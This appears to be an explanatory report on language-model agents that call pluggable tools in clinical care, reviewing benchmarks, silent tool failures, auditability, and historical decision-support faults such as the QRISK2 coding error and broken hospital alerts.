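# Language-Model Agents with Pluggable Tools in Clinical Care: Reliability, Auditability and Silent Failures

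## What is a clinical agent with a tool registry?

A clinical agent with a tool registry is a medical AI system in which a language model uses outside programs, usually called tools, to answer questions or carry out tasks. Staff can edit the registry, which lists the tools, without retraining the model. The tools include drug-interaction databases, risk calculators, models that analyze medical images and interfaces to the patient record. Developers build such systems because a language model on its own has no information about the patient, and its medical information stops at the date its training ended.

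A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It works from a single stretch of text, called its context, which holds the instructions, the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. The list of tools and the tools' replies also reach the model as text in that context.

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "agent" only for systems with an explicit mechanism for working in steps. The mechanism can be a loop in which one output shapes the next operation, calls to external tools or databases, memory that persists between steps, or several modules with delegated roles. Any one of these is enough, but a model that answers a medical question in one pass does not qualify. This report focuses on agents that combine the first two,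 calling tools and reading the results before they answer or act.

Ordinary software around the model supplies the tool list, carries out the calls and returns the replies. Together, the model and this software form the orchestrator, the part of the system that determines which tool to call, with what inputs, and how to use the result. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, retrospective data and small expert panels.

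### One request, from question to answer

In a hypothetical case, a physician is treating a 74-year-old woman who takes simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and types a question asking whether it is safe to add clarithromycin, an antibiotic. The correct answer is no, because clarithromycin blocks the enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body, and the build-up can cause severe muscle damage.

Before the question arrives, the software has already placed the tool registry in the model's context. One entry might look like this:

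```
name:         check_drug_interactions
description:  Finds known interactions between a proposed drug
              and the drugs a patient already takes.
input:        proposed_drug (text); current_drugs (list of text)
output:       interactions (list of: drug pair, severity, advice)
```

This is the tool's descriptor, the only information the model has about the tool when selecting one. The model is not given the database behind the entry or the code that queries it.

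The model lacks the patient's medication list, so it first calls a record tool, which returns simvastatin and a blood-pressure drug. The model then writes a second call with the name of the interaction checker and the two inputs. The surrounding software stops the model's output, checks that the inputs have the right format and passes the request to a wrapper. The wrapper is code that translates the request for the outside service and reshapes the reply. The reply lists one severe interaction, with the advice not to combine the drugs. The software adds that text to the context, and the model resumes and writes its answer. The stored sequence of written reasoning, calls, replies and answer is called the trace.

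Suppose the model passes on a brand name the database does not recognise. A well-built tool would return an error, but a poorly built one finds no match and returns an empty list. It would return the same empty list for a harmless combination.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) call a failure signalled when the tool's reply reports that the call failed, as with a server error or a timeout. In an unsignalled failure, the status is still "ok" but the content is empty, corrupted, redacted, outdated, cut short or missing the field that the question needs. Unsignalled failures are more commonly called silent failures, a term that also covers a reply that is complete and plausible but wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) gives the example of a cache that returns an old value of the correct data type.

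Some silent failures are easier to notice than others. A garbled value is visible in the reply, but an interaction list that predates the latest safety warning looks the same as a current one, so an agent could detect the problem only by comparing the list with something else. Deployed systems produce both kinds of failure. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes an agent that mistook a stored web error page for content and produced a confident analysis from it. In that system, people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures.

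### Databases, calculators and image models go wrong differently

A drug-interaction database gives wrong answers when an entry is missing or out of date. The same error affects every patient who takes that pair of drugs, which makes it dangerous at scale, but it is also fairly easy to repair because correcting the entry fixes it for all of them. Noticing that an entry is missing is harder, since a database rarely distinguishes "no interaction exists" from "nobody has entered one".

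Calculators have no such gaps. They apply a fixed formula, and handing the arithmetic to one removes a source of error from the model's own working. What remains is the choice of inputs and of formula. Prescribers halve the dose of clarithromycin when kidney function is severely reduced, with creatinine clearance below 30 millilitres per minute as the usual threshold. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates clearance for a woman as

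(140 − age) × weight in kilograms × 0.85 ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL).

If the patient in the example weighs 52 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.4, the result is 29, just below the threshold. If the agent passes her weight in pounds, the same calculator returns 64. The arithmetic is correct both times, and 64 is an unremarkable value for a woman of her age. The result can also depend on a tool's version. Another widely used set of kidney equations changed in 2021, when its developers removed a term for race, so two tools with near-identical descriptors can give different values for the same patient.

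Image models are the hardest of the three to check because their errors vary from case to case. A network that classifies brain scans correctly 84% of the time is wrong on about one scan in six, but its overall accuracy can't be used to identify which ones. No one can correct these errors by editing an entry. Accuracy measured at one hospital also may not hold at another. Fan and colleagues list differences in equipment, acquisition protocols and data quality among the reasons agents that rely on images generalise less well across institutions.

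### The standards underneath: MCP and FHIR

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, so hospitals don't have to write a new connection for every pairing of the two. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026) and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, according to the project's blog. In their release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits by July 2026.

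An agent's software sends a server one standard request to list its tools and another to run one of them. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry in the list has a name, a description and an input format, and may include an output format and notes on the tool's behaviour. If a tool fails in a way its developer foresaw, it returns a reply with a standard error flag set to true. If the entry defines an output format, the agent's software should check replies against it. This check catches a missing field but not a wrong value in the right field.

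The MCP specification allows a server to change its tool list over time, and the standard fields of a tool's entry include neither a version number for the tool nor a date for the data it uses. Developers can add this information, for instance by writing the version into the tool's name or attaching an optional modification time to a reply, but the protocol does not require it. A drug-interaction tool can therefore comply fully with MCP without giving the agent any sign that its data are three years old.

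FHIR, short for Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, is a standard for the patient record itself. It divides the record into uniform units called resources, such as a prescription or a laboratory result, and sets rules for how software reads and writes them. The standards body HL7 publishes it. HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)* lists 5.0.0 as the current version, with Release 6 at the voting stage, but working systems often use older releases. *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests agents on record-based tasks, uses Release 4 to resemble production systems and names Epic and Oracle Health among the vendors that support FHIR.

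*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out that people often conflate FHIR and MCP. In the clarithromycin example, FHIR governs the format in which the hospital's record system returns the medication list, while MCP governs how the agent finds and calls the tool that fetches it. Neither standard supplies clinical judgement about what the data mean. *MedBeads* (2026) notes that a clinician reading a chart can tell a superseded note from a current one and connect a laboratory trend to a drug, whereas FHIR resources alone leave many of those links implicit.

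### MedOrch as a worked example

*MedOrch* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that follows this pattern closely. The system uses a general-purpose reasoning model, either GPT-4o or o1-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. When it starts, it inserts the whole tool registry into the model's context, including each tool's description, input and output specification, and examples of use. Some other medical agents learn a fixed set of tools during training and must be retrained to use a new one. MedOrch instead relies on the model's ability to follow instructions and examples in its context.

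Those instructions teach the model to write special markers in the middle of its reasoning, with a different marker for each type of action, such as a database query, a web search or an image analysis. When a marker appears, the system extracts the query and its relevant context from the reasoning and sends them to the matching tool (routing). The tool runs and produces an output (execution), which the system inserts into the reasoning (integration). The model then continues from there, and the loop ends when it writes a conclusion without another marker.

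He and colleagues also put the process as a formula. It is the product of two probabilities, one for the reasoning and one for the answer:

$$P(\text{reasoning})=\prod_t P(r_t \mid q,\,k_{\le t},\,e_{\le t},\,r_{<t})$$

$$P(\text{answer})=\prod_t P(a_t \mid q,\,k,\,e,\,r,\,a_{<t})$$

Here *q* is the question, *r* the reasoning, *a* the answer, *e* the tool outputs and *k* background knowledge, while *t* counts tokens. Each new token of reasoning depends on the question and on all the reasoning and tool outputs so far, and the answer depends on all of it. The formula has no term for whether a tool output is correct. Once a wrong value enters *e*, it can influence everything the model writes afterwards.

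The tools range from a thin wrapper around a web search engine to substantial software. One converts plain-language requests into database queries, and another writes and runs short programs. For Alzheimer's disease, the system adds a neural network that classifies brain scans, with an accuracy of 84.34% on its own test set, and a tool that summarises a patient's measurements over time. The summary tool carries the last value forward across gaps shorter than three months and interpolates linearly across longer ones, so the trend given to the model can be based partly on values that nobody measured.

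#### What the accuracy figures mean

The main result is 93.26% accuracy on 638 questions that ask whether a patient has Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or neither, compared with 89.05% for the next best system. But in the 93.26% figure, a question counts as correct if any one of five attempts gives the right diagnosis. This rule is very generous for a question with three options, because five independent random guesses would include the right answer about 87% of the time. A physician who received conflicting answers from the five attempts would also have no way of knowing which to believe.

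MedOrch with o1-mini scored 88.71% on a single attempt, slightly below the comparison system. With a majority vote over five attempts, it scored 89.93%, which was 0.88 percentage points ahead. The standard error is about 1.2 points for 638 questions at nearly 90% accuracy, so the two systems are best treated as tied.

The other results are more modest.

| Task | MedOrch with o1-mini | Best comparison system |
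|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's diagnosis, one attempt | 88.71% | 89.05% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis, majority of five | 89.93% | 89.05% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis, any of five | 93.26% | 89.05% |
| Later diagnosis from earlier visits, one attempt | 38.61% | 31.01% |
| Chest X-ray, macro AUC | 61.2 | 55.5 |
| Chest X-ray, macro F1 | 25.5 | 21.1 |
| Questions on records and X-rays combined, any of five | 54.47% | 60.98% |

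Predicting a patient's later diagnosis from earlier visits is a three-way choice as well, so random guessing would score 33%. MedOrch's 38.61% is only slightly better. For chest X-rays, the macro AUC measures how well a system ranks images with a finding above images without it, averaged over 14 findings. Chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100, so MedOrch's 61.2 is much closer to chance. The F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, is low for every system compared. MedOrch scored highest on both measures, but the other systems also performed poorly.

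On questions that combine record tables with X-rays, MedOrch trailed a stronger system even under the lenient five-attempt rule. He and colleagues reasonably respond that the stronger system depended on query templates that four graduate students had spent about two months writing, while MedOrch needed none. For many hospitals, avoiding that setup work may matter more than the six-percentage-point gap.

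#### Easy extension and traceability: demonstrated or asserted?

For a pluggable system, the claim that developers can add tools through the registry without changing the core matters more than accuracy. The evidence is that the same architecture ran with one set of tools for Alzheimer's disease and with others for X-rays and record questions. This shows that the core is reusable, but not what happens to a working system when its tools change. He and colleagues did not measure performance before and after adding a tool to an existing set. Nor did they replace a tool with a newer version, remove one, or feed the model a faulty reply. They only suggest adding a drug-interaction checker and a cardiovascular risk calculator, two of the most obvious clinical additions. The claim of "no retraining" applies only to the reasoning model, since the team had to train the brain-scan network for its task.

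The other claim is that clinicians can follow and verify each step. MedOrch does record its reasoning, its tool calls and the replies. As evidence, the paper gives a figure showing several reasoning paths for one patient, and a sample transcript with placeholders for the patient and the finding. No clinician reviewed traces in the study, so it is unknown whether a reader would spot a wrong tool reply. In one path in the figure, the model starts from spinal-fluid measurements and cognitive scores and concludes that the patient has Alzheimer's disease. In another, it starts from the brain scan and concludes that the same patient has mild cognitive impairment. Although He and colleagues present this as a useful range of perspectives, seeing both paths in full does not settle which diagnosis is right.

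MedOrch is typical of its field in this respect. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) scored 49 studies of healthcare agents against a common list of capabilities. About 76% fully implemented a connection to outside knowledge, but about 98% had no way to detect and correct drift, the gradual change that makes a once-valid system unreliable.

### Reliability, traceability and auditability

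Papers on clinical agents often conflate reliability, traceability and auditability. Reliability means that the system gives correct answers and continues to do so over time. Traceability means that its steps are visible. Auditability is more demanding, because it requires that an outsider who was not present can later establish what happened and why. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly, as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after execution.

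A system can have one of these properties without the others. An agent that always gives the correct advice on clarithromycin but stores nothing is reliable, but no one can trace how it reached that advice. Another agent might wrongly declare the combination safe after the database returns an empty reply, but record the reply so that the error can be traced.

The gap between traceability and auditability is easier to overlook. If the patient suffers muscle damage, an investigator might open the trace four months later and find a call with both drug names and a reply listing no interactions. When the investigator repeats the call, the database returns a severe warning. The entry may have been missing during the original call, the wrapper may have dropped it, or someone may have altered the log. If the trace has no database version, no copy of the reply from before the wrapper reshaped it and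 no protection against editing, the investigator cannot tell which happened, even though every step was visible at the time.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an even barer log, which records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the returned data. In the paper's terms, the log covers the action, but nobody can recover it. The paper sets out five conditions for a sound audit: the record must allow an auditor to reconstruct the actions, see their context, decide whether they complied with policy, trace who or what was responsible, and trust that the evidence is intact. A missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. If a hospital requires its agents to use interaction data no more than 30 days old, and the log has no field for the data's date, an auditor cannot tell whether an agent complied.

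Some research environments make tool calls easier to audit. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that review patient records, logs every tool call so that evaluators can replay it and check whether the evidence an agent retrieved supports its final report. Replay works because the benchmark's records do not change. A hospital's drug database changes over time, so its auditors would need a stored copy of what the tool returned at the time of the call.

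## How much do external tools improve clinical accuracy?

Tools help most when a task consists of applying a fixed formula to known values. On such tasks, calculators have cut wrong answers by more than four-fifths. The benefit is smaller and less well measured when the agent must first find the values in a patient's record. Many of the remaining errors occur at that step, even though the tools work correctly.

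### The case for calculators

In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell, Chu and colleagues (2025) first tested ChatGPT without added tools. It answered wrongly in one-third of 212 trials across 48 calculation tasks. The team's preprint, *Augmentation of ChatGPT with Clinician-Informed Tools Improves Performance on Medical Calculation Tasks* (2023), gives the model as the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

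The team then ran 10,000 trials with LLaMA-based and GPT-based models to compare three kinds of help. Retrieval finds reference text and adds it to the model's context. A code interpreter runs short programs that the model writes. The third was OpenMedCalc, the team's own set of task-specific calculators. *Why Are Large Language Models Bad at Medical Math?* explains that the team built it because existing calculator websites are designed for people and AI systems could not use them.

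The task-specific calculators helped most. Wrong answers fell from 88% to 16% for the LLaMA-based models and from 64% to 4.8% for the GPT-based ones. This is probably because a calculator handles both the formula and the arithmetic, whereas retrieval leaves the arithmetic to the model and a code interpreter relies on the model to remember the formula. The GPT-based models did much worse unaided in this larger trial than ChatGPT had in the first one, so the size of the gain depends partly on the model's unaided accuracy.

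### Do newer models still need them?

The first results on the field's standard test, *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), come from models that are now several generations old. The test has 1,047 patient notes, each with one of 55 common scores or measurements to calculate. GPT-4, the best of the eight models tested, got 20.8% right when it answered directly, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example. Without the example, the most common error was using a wrong formula or scoring rule.

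Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, put the formula in the prompt so that the model didn't have to remember it. On 1,100 questions from a corrected version of the benchmark, this raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. With a slightly fuller prompt, GLM-4.6V still got 198 questions wrong. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model with search and other tools, solved 140 of these. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2-Thinking would score 95–97% overall, assuming that it also solves everything the weaker model solved. A strong recent model may therefore need little outside help beyond the correct formula and a way to run the arithmetic.

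The same audit found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. One calculated the Charlson index, a score that estimates the risk of death from a patient's other illnesses, and gave no points for liver disease because a field name was misspelled ("liver_diease"). The code ran normally, and the wrong totals went into the answer key. Like a missing database entry, such a mistake affects every patient it applies to.

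Newer models still have trouble with complicated formulas. *Benchmarking large language models for cardiovascular risk stratification using clinical vignettes* tested eleven models on SCORE2, a European formula for ten-year cardiovascular risk. The models extracted the traditional risk factors almost perfectly from 30 short case descriptions. But all but one model miscalculated the risk by more than five percentage points on average, and ten of the eleven systematically underestimated it. Simpler numerical tasks now cause little trouble. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, GPT-5-mini scored at least 99% on every task, including finding the largest nodule diameter in a report.

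The best recent evidence from real patients comes from a German heart centre. *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented Cardiovascular Risk Scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scores for stroke, bleeding and surgical risk. The models worked from routine reports on 179 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and 76 with a severely narrowed aortic valve. In one set-up, the model only extracted the patient's data, and ordinary code calculated the score. The team measured agreement with expert reviewers on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

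| Source of the score | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Model extracts data, code calculates | 0.78 |
| Model with retrieval | 0.39 |
| Model alone | 0.32 |
| Treating physicians' documented scores | 0.31 |

This gain cannot all be attributed to the calculator, because the best-performing set-up also included expert-curated knowledge and separated extraction from calculation in advance. An agent with a tool registry has to decide for itself whether to use a calculator, and which one.

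### AgentMD: 2,164 calculators from PubMed abstracts

Writing calculators by hand is slow, and many published risk scores never become usable software. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated this work in *AgentMD*. Their keyword search of PubMed, a large index of medical research, returned 339,952 articles from January 2000 to April 2023. GPT-3.5 read the titles and abstracts and selected 33,033 articles that seemed to describe a new risk score. GPT-4 then used these articles to draft 24,190 calculators, each with program code, eligibility rules and a guide to interpreting the result.

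GPT-4 then compared every draft with its abstract on six points, such as whether the parameters matched exactly. Only 2,164 drafts, about 9%, passed all six, and these became the RiskCalcs collection. The main weakness is that GPT-4 checked its own work and had only the abstract to check it against. If an abstract left out a scoring detail given in the full paper, neither drafting nor checking could recover it.

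Three annotators checked the 50 most cited calculators and 50 chosen at random from the rest. On average, they rated the scoring logic as 87.6% correct and the interpretation as 89.0% correct. For each calculator, an annotator also worked through five sets of invented patient values by hand. AgentMD's results matched the hand calculations in 91.6% of these 500 tests. The match rate fell to 84.0% in another 100 tests, which included harder cases with values close to a decision boundary. Errors near a boundary matter more than most because a small change there can move a patient into a different risk group.

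Jin and colleagues wrote RiskQA to test the whole process. Its 350 multiple-choice questions describe a patient without naming the calculator to use. AgentMD with GPT-4 answered 87.7% correctly, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 without the calculators. The calculators helped the weaker GPT-3.5 less, raising its accuracy from 32.1% to 54.6%.

This comparison favours the tools because the team built the questions from calculators that had already passed the human check, so a correct calculator was always available. A right answer also did not always mean a right choice of tool. AgentMD initially selected the intended calculator for 82.3% of the 350 questions, so it must have answered at least 19 correctly after first choosing a different one.

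Results on real notes were weaker. Jin and colleagues used AgentMD to apply 16 common emergency calculators to 698 notes from Yale's emergency department, and physicians reviewed the five patients with the highest calculated risk for each calculator. Where the patient was at least partly eligible for the calculator, they judged 52.3% of the calculations correct and another 28.5% partly correct. Two calculators, one for chest pain and one for neck injuries, did especially badly because AgentMD made wrong assumptions about values missing from the notes. Reviewing only the highest-risk results may have favored cases where an error had inflated the score, so the figures may not apply to all 698 notes.

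### Four errors that remain when the tool works

Even if every calculator and database in the registry is correct, an agent can fail to call a tool, choose the wrong one, enter the wrong inputs or misread the output.

#### Not calling the tool

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) reviews a cancer-care agent that its developers tested on 20 fictional patients. The agent made 56 of the 64 required tool calls correctly, and the other eight were missing or wrong.

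Longer tasks leave more room for omissions. *PhysicianBench* sets 100 tasks based on real consultations between primary care physicians and specialists, which take an average of 27 tool calls each. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models in the May 2026 results, completed 46.3% of the tasks on a single attempt and 28% on all three attempts. When GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, it had usually written the correct order in its note but never placed it in the record system. A physician who read only the note could reasonably assume that the order had been placed.

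#### Choosing the wrong tool

*Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support* (Wan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could pick the right calculator for a clinical situation. On a subset of 100 questions, OpenAI's o1 scored highest among the models, at 66.0%, while two human annotators averaged 79.5%. The strongest models' errors came more often from misunderstanding the case than from gaps in their knowledge of the calculators, which caused only 7.1% of errors.

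In patient records, the equivalent mistake is searching the wrong part of the record. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions about real, anonymised patients. One question was how many times a patient had output from an ostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen, since a certain date. The agent searched the patient's procedures, found no match and answered 0. The correct answer was 68, but the agent missed these measurements because the hospital stored them as observations.

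#### Passing wrong inputs

In *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of their own entry in a competition on treatment decisions. Across 2,079 questions, they counted 342,515 tool calls that lacked a required input, more than 99% of all failed calls. The average of about 165 per question suggests that the system kept repeating faulty calls instead of correcting them. The entry's accuracy was 69.6%. The system that Xie and Zhang (2025) describe in *CureAgent* reached 83.8% and took second place in its track, so the count is better evidence about one poorly connected system than about agents in general.

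Demirhan and colleagues also report that 154 of 155 repeated questions received a different answer letter, which they treat as extreme instability. That figure is hard to accept, because even random guesses among four or five options would have matched on 30 to 40 of the repeats. It seems more likely that the answer options, or their order, differed between the copies of each question.

An input that is valid but wrong is more dangerous than a missing one, which is relatively easy to handle because the tool can reject the call. In FHIR-AgentBench, one agent searched for a patient's breathing rate under the standard international code, but the hospital used a local code. The search found nothing, so the agent reported that no measurement existed for that day, although there was one from two o'clock that morning.

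A small instruction can sometimes fix such errors. Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, asked two older models for patients' latest laboratory results. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 42.5% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 54.5%. Both scored 100% with the same records and search tool after the team told them to sort the results by date.

#### Misreading the reply

An agent can also retrieve the right data and still answer incorrectly. In FHIR-AgentBench, an agent had to find how many times a patient was prescribed famotidine, a stomach-acid drug, during the last hospital stay. It retrieved all the relevant prescriptions, but each one only linked to a separate entry with the drug's name. The agent looked for the name in the prescriptions themselves, found nothing and answered 0 instead of 1.

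This type of error dominated the results. One agent, using OpenAI's o4-mini, retrieved 71% of the records it needed but answered only 20% of the questions correctly. When Lee and colleagues let it write code to process the records, its accuracy rose to 50%, the best result in the study, although it retrieved slightly fewer of the records it needed (68%).

ART found a similar gap. The two models that could retrieve every laboratory value after the change in instructions were much less reliable at using the values. GPT-4o-mini calculated 28% of 24-hour averages correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%. On tasks where the agent had to decide whether a value was abnormal and, if so, order treatment, they scored 32% and 38%. Newer models have probably improved on these figures, but the problem remains. In PhysicianBench, clinical reasoning accounted for about half of all failed checkpoints, compared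 with 12% for data retrieval. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described a patient as not taking a certain class of stomach-acid drug when the chart listed one.

Several of these examples end with a confident "0" or "none found". Software cannot treat every such answer as an error, because about 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have an empty answer.

### A constructed example: the missing stroke

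Suppose a physician asks an agent whether a 60-year-old man with atrial fibrillation needs a blood thinner. The condition can cause clots that travel to the brain, and physicians estimate this risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score. The man's coded list of diagnoses includes high blood pressure. He also had a stroke nine years ago, but it is recorded only in a scanned letter from another hospital.

The agent reads the coded list, selects the right calculator and passes on the high blood pressure alone.

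| Criterion | Points available | From the agent's inputs | From the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke or similar event | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vascular disease | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Female sex | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** | **3** |

The calculator correctly returns 1 for the inputs it received, but the man's true score is 3. Guidelines generally recommend a blood thinner for men who score 2 or more and leave more room for judgement at 1. The error could make a clearly recommended treatment seem optional for a patient whose earlier stroke puts him at high risk of another.

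As with the weight in pounds in the kidney example, the result looks ordinary, and testing the calculator would not reveal the mistake. It occurred earlier, when the absence of a stroke code was taken to mean "no stroke". Faulty inputs have also caused harm outside the laboratory, as in the British incident with the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator.

Missing history of this kind is common. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Extracting CHA₂DS₂-VASc Risk Factors from Unstructured Clinical Notes* (Adejumo, Thangaraj and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to search 1,000 notes. The model identified a stroke or a similar, shorter event in 62.9% of them, while the structured data recorded one in only 45.5%.

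A benchmark could also miss the error. PhysicianBench grades this score by comparing the agent's answer with a value calculated from the patient's coded diagnoses. For the man in the example, that value would also be 1, so the agent would pass unless a physician reviewing the benchmark's tasks had noticed the letter.

One partial remedy is to let the calculator accept "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no". When AgentMD recognises that a value is missing, it does something similar by calculating a best and a worst case. With the stroke entered as unknown, the result would be "1 to 3", which gives the physician a reason to look further. But this only works if the agent does not mistake an incomplete list of diagnoses for a complete one.

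### What happens when the workload grows

Most of these tests give an agent one question at a time, whereas a hospital system may receive many at once. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (npj Health Systems, 2026) compared two designs on batches of 5 to 80 tasks, which involved retrieving information, extracting data and calculating doses. One design used a single agent for the whole batch, while the other used an orchestrator to give each task to a separate worker agent.

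| Design | Accuracy with 5 tasks | Accuracy with 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 73.1% | 16.6% |
| Orchestrator with dedicated workers | 90.6% | 65.3% |

With 80 tasks, the single agent got about 13 right and the orchestrated system about 52. The orchestrated design also used up to 65 times fewer tokens. It may be more accurate because each worker has only its own task in its context, while the single agent must pick out the relevant details from 80 sets of instructions and replies. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in FHIR-AgentBench, where agents that retrieved all the necessary records answered fewer questions correctly when they also retrieved many irrelevant ones.

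The orchestrated system still got about one in three tasks wrong at the largest batch size, which is far too many for dosing without human review. A hospital that tests an agent on one question at a time could therefore greatly overestimate how well it will perform on a busy day.

More elaborate agent systems do not always improve performance enough to justify the extra computation and delay. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) found only modest gains from agent systems, which used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long to respond. Built-in safeguards filtered out 89.9% of fabricated content, but fabrications remained common in the output.

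## Where is information lost between a medical source and the agent?

An agent's answer can be wrong even when the medical database is correct and the agent uses its tools sensibly, because information can be lost between them. This problem is older than language models. For about seven years, a heart-risk calculator in British general practice gave some patients wrong scores because of a fault in the software that supplied its inputs.

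### QRISK2: a sound formula with the wrong inputs

QRISK2, developed by the company ClinRisk, estimates a person's risk of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a record system used by about 2,600 general practices. In April 2016, TPP discovered that the built-in version could give wrong scores, possibly since 2009. It fixed the fault in June. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) gave TPP's estimate of 260,000 to 270,000 affected patients, or about 100 per practice.

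The fault lay in the translation between two sets of clinical codes. QRISK2 identified a patient's conditions from Read 2 codes, while SystmOne stored them as CTV3 codes. According to TPP, some codes were already missing from QRISK2 before the company integrated it, and errors in mapping one set to the other made the problem worse. If the code for a patient's kidney disease had no counterpart on QRISK2's list, for example, the software would fill in the form as though the patient did not have the disease.

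Geddes explained in *In full*, NHS England's letter to the affected practices, that the problem arose when the software filled in the calculator from the patient's record, or when practices used the scores to search for patients. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the values themselves got the right score, as did anyone who used the online version. Testing the calculator on its own would not have revealed the problem, as with the missing stroke in the previous section.

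The medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk to patients low, and Geddes reported that the average error seemed relatively small. Even so, some patients could have missed treatment. National guidance recommended offering statins to people with a risk above 10% (20% until 2014) if lifestyle changes were not enough. Someone with a true risk of 11% and a score of 9% might never have been offered one.

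Repairing the software did not show which past decisions had been wrong. The new scores used each patient's latest data, so a changed score could be due to the fault, the patient's greater age or treatment since the original score. No one could calculate an untreated score for patients already on statins, because the drug had lowered their cholesterol. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) gave practices until 31 October 2017, 16 months after the fix, to finish the follow-up.

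### Hospital alerts that failed unnoticed

Hospital record systems contain many simple rules that display an alert when a patient's data meet certain conditions. The rules depend on codes and drug lists that other people maintain, so a change to a code or list can break a rule. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four such failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missing or extra by comparing the actual number with the trend before and after each fault.

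| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099 | 9,774 missing alerts in just over three years |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions that could never be true | 176,708 missing alerts in 850 days |
| Anti-clotting drug for heart patients | An outside service returned an empty drug class | 69,592 surplus alerts in 19 days |
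| All reminders in the system | A software upgrade | 859,182 surplus alerts in a few days |

One patient can trigger the same alert many times, so the number of people affected was much smaller.

The amiodarone fault was hard to spot because it developed slowly. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. It failed only for people who started the drug after November 2009, and even they did not need the test until they had taken the drug for a year. The fault was discovered in February 2013, when the alert did not appear during one of the researchers' demonstrations of the system.

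The lead-test fault also left little evidence. The staff's change log had no entry for it, and the system's automatic log was faulty. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find out that someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should match.

The fault in the anti-clotting alert is the one most like a failure in an agent's tool call. The rule relied on an outside service to identify the relevant drugs. After a server restart, the service began returning an empty drug class. This was a valid reply, so the rule treated every patient with coronary artery disease as if they were taking no anti-clotting drug and recommended one. Users complained almost immediately about the extra alerts. If the rule had instead warned against combining these drugs with another medicine, the same empty reply would have switched the warning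 off, and probably no one would have complained.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, 27 of whom had seen at least one malfunction at their organisation. User reports were by far the most common way of finding malfunctions, which suggests that many missing alerts remain undiscovered. The sample was small and not representative, but Wright, Ai and colleagues (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018) later found similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including failures after updates to code sets.

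#### Eye drops that count as heart medicine

A drug list can also be complete but lack the detail needed to answer the question. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in how software handled a drug's route, meaning whether the patient swallows it, injects it or puts it in the eye.

Several organisations had an alert that recommended a beta blocker for certain heart patients who were not already taking one. Their lists of beta blockers included timolol, which many people use as eye drops for glaucoma. A heart patient using timolol eye drops counted as treated, so the alert did not fire. An agent checking for beta blockers with a tool based on such a list would get a misleading "yes" for this patient.

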